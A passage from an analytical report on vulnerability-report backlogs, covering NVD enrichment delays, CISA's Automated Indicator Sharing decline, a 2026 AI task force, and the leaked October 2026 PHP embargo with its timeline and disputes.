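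The example assumes that software removes every duplicate without taking any of the analysts' time. In practice some get through, and an analyst has to spend time on each. Bad reports take time too, and according to Daubois, ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The table shows how the wait changes if every report in the queue takes equal effort.

| Scenario | New reports in the queue each week | Backlog after ten weeks | Wait |
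|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicates removed | 1,000 | 7,500 | 30 weeks |
| 80% of duplicates removed | 520 | 2,700 | About 11 weeks |
| All duplicates removed | 400 | 1,500 | 6 weeks |
| All removed, but a third fewer analysts | 400 | About 2,330 | 14 weeks |
| All removed, and capacity for 400 | 400 | 0 | None |

Better duplicate removal helps a great deal, but even perfect software would leave 400 reports a week when the analysts can test only 250. To stop the backlog from growing, the clearinghouse would need more analysts, faster validation or fewer bad reports. Ranking reports by urgency doesn't shrink the queue. If the analysts tested 40 urgent reports immediately each week, the others would wait about seven weeks instead of six.

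Software that merges reports too readily can make the figures look better while doing harm. If it wrongly treated 5% of the distinct reports as duplicates, it would discard 20 every week, including some that describe real flaws, and the backlog would grow by only 130.

A clearinghouse should also count the duplicate reports it removes. If five people find the same flaw in a month, an attacker may well find it next, so the clearinghouse should give that flaw higher priority.

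### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has had this problem since 2024. NIST analysts enrich CVE records by adding information such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected versions. Security scanners use the list to match flaws to installed products. In February 2024 the contract for this work lapsed, and enrichment almost stopped.

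NIST hired a new contractor in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), meeting that deadline would have required processing about 6,200 vulnerabilities a month. NIST never processed more than 5,000 a month, and even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have handled only about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. The auditors expected more than 60,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, or about 5,000 a month, so NIST would barely keep pace even if it matched its best month every month.

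NIST also handled many urgent flaws late. The auditors examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and found that NIST took more than one weekday to enrich 34% of them. That standard was strict, but federal agencies have only two weeks to repair such flaws. CISA had started its own enrichment program, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. From at least March to July 2025, NIST's public dashboard showed wrong figures for two categories of unprocessed flaws, so outsiders couldn't reliably measure the backlog.

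In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It said CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that it would now prioritize the most critical ones, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there".

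The figure of 27,000 is therefore a poor guide to the current backlog, which could shrink without the work being done because NIST no longer plans to process many of the older records. The new policy is sensible, since a late entry for a serious flaw does more harm than a missing entry for a minor one. But less critical flaws in little-known AI tools may now go without a list of affected versions. New products also take analysts longest, because NIST's dictionary doesn't contain their names yet. Enrichment would do little for a behavioral flaw in a hosted model, because customers have no version to check.

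### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing had the opposite problem, because it received too little information. The inspector general of CISA's parent department (DHS OIG, 2022) reported that the number of federal participants grew by more than 15% in 2019 and 2020, and the number of non-federal participants by 13%, but that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

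A later audit, described by The Record, found that the number of participants in the system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of shared indicators fell by 93%, largely because one key federal agency stopped sharing them over unspecified security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that contributed information.

A channel that gets most of its information from one participant can appear to work well until that participant leaves. Channels should therefore publish their largest contributor's share along with the total. They should also report how often recipients found a warning useful, since even a million web addresses may protect nobody if they are out of date.

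DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) concluded that CISA had met the requirements of the 2015 information-sharing act but hadn't finalized its plans for continuing the system. According to HSToday's *OIG*, CISA had made progress since the 2024 review, such as classifying indicators properly. These findings matter for oversight, but a bank deciding whether to connect would learn more from the number of attacks the system had helped stop.

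### CISA's capacity and the White House task force

In the hypothetical backlog, losing a third of the analysts lengthens the wait from 6 weeks to 14. CISA has lost about a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because CERT/CC's analysts do much of the work on individual vulnerabilities, and it is unclear how many of the people who left CISA handled reports.

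The administration argued in its 2025 budget proposal that the cuts would return CISA to its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. CISA can still act quickly, as it did with its same-day alert on the PHP flaws. Some of the capacity problems predate the cuts. CISA gave NIST nearly $3.8 million for the NVD in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, but didn't renew the money the following year, before President Trump returned to office.

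The dispute over CISA's role sharpened in October 2026, when Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes Trump's statement that it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA already does much of that work for cybersecurity but was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, though it may have a role behind the scenes.

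*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027, and told AI labs to report incidents.

Critics doubt it can work well with infrastructure operators without CISA. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told two House subcommittees that Congress needed to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). One argument for the administration's choice is that the intelligence director knows what foreign hackers are doing, which helps decide which flaws are urgent.

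However, a company may hesitate to report an unpatched flaw to an intelligence official. The 2015 act may not protect a report that goes straight to the task force instead of through Homeland Security. And if the task force only coordinates, it will add another recipient for reports without adding anyone to validate them.

### How the PHP embargo leaked

The leaked embargo on the PHP flaws of October 2026 is unusually well documented. The dates below come mainly from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026), and Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026).

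| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same root cause |
| August 24 | Wiz reports another way to exploit it |
| September 25 | A developer submits the fix, which ends up changing 390 files |
| October 16 | Chainguard finds the flaw with a basic prompt to an AI model, after a tip that something was coming in PHP |
| October 17 | First known attempt to exploit the flaws |
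| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of schedule |

The time to fix was 71 days counted from the August reports, but about two years counted from 2024, when a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw. The PHP Foundation called the longer delay a "structural failure". PHP's security team has since begun moving from consensus to majority decisions.

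Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, said that close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo. Several disclosures broke it on October 20. An anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots of it reached social media before it came down. A screenshot of Calif's attack tool and a short video of an attack also leaked. Then the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws and posted both CVE numbers. The Hacker News poster's identity doesn't seem to be public.

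According to Daubois, the rumors from the leak were right about how serious the flaws were, but the most repeated advice, to turn off a setting for tracking uploads, helped only against the second flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois had read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's advisory listed first for the more serious flaw. An administrator who followed the rumors could have felt safe while the server was still open to attack.

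Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended releasing the fix more than six hours early. He said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that much about the flaw was already public, and that Chainguard had found it with little effort. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaw. Barnes agreed with Adermann, arguing that such reports can't be enough to end an embargo because someone is always probing. Lorenc's point about effort is stronger, because keeping a flaw secret does little good if anyone with a good model can discover it overnight. But that justified asking the whole group to publish sooner, not releasing the fix while other members were still packaging it. A written rule on what counts as confirmed exploitation might have prevented the dispute.

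Some of the damage came from precautions. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, according to Greig. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed.

It is harder to say how many servers attackers broke into. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, found no initial wave of mass hacks and concluded that the embargo had largely held. The biggest hosting companies had received fixes before the public. Whittaker also credited luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The worst damage may have come later, since Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability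 post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, wrote in a November 4 headline that a new chained exploit "ravages servers".

The leak can't have caused every attack, because the first attempt came three days before the CVE numbers began to circulate. The attacker had either stolen the details, which a count of public leaks would miss, or found the flaw independently, which no embargo can prevent.

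Having several independent finders by late August was a good reason to shorten the embargo. But the fix was unusually large, and rushing it could have broken websites or left part of the hole open. Even after ten weeks of work, one fix was incomplete, and PHP had to repair it in November along with six other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).
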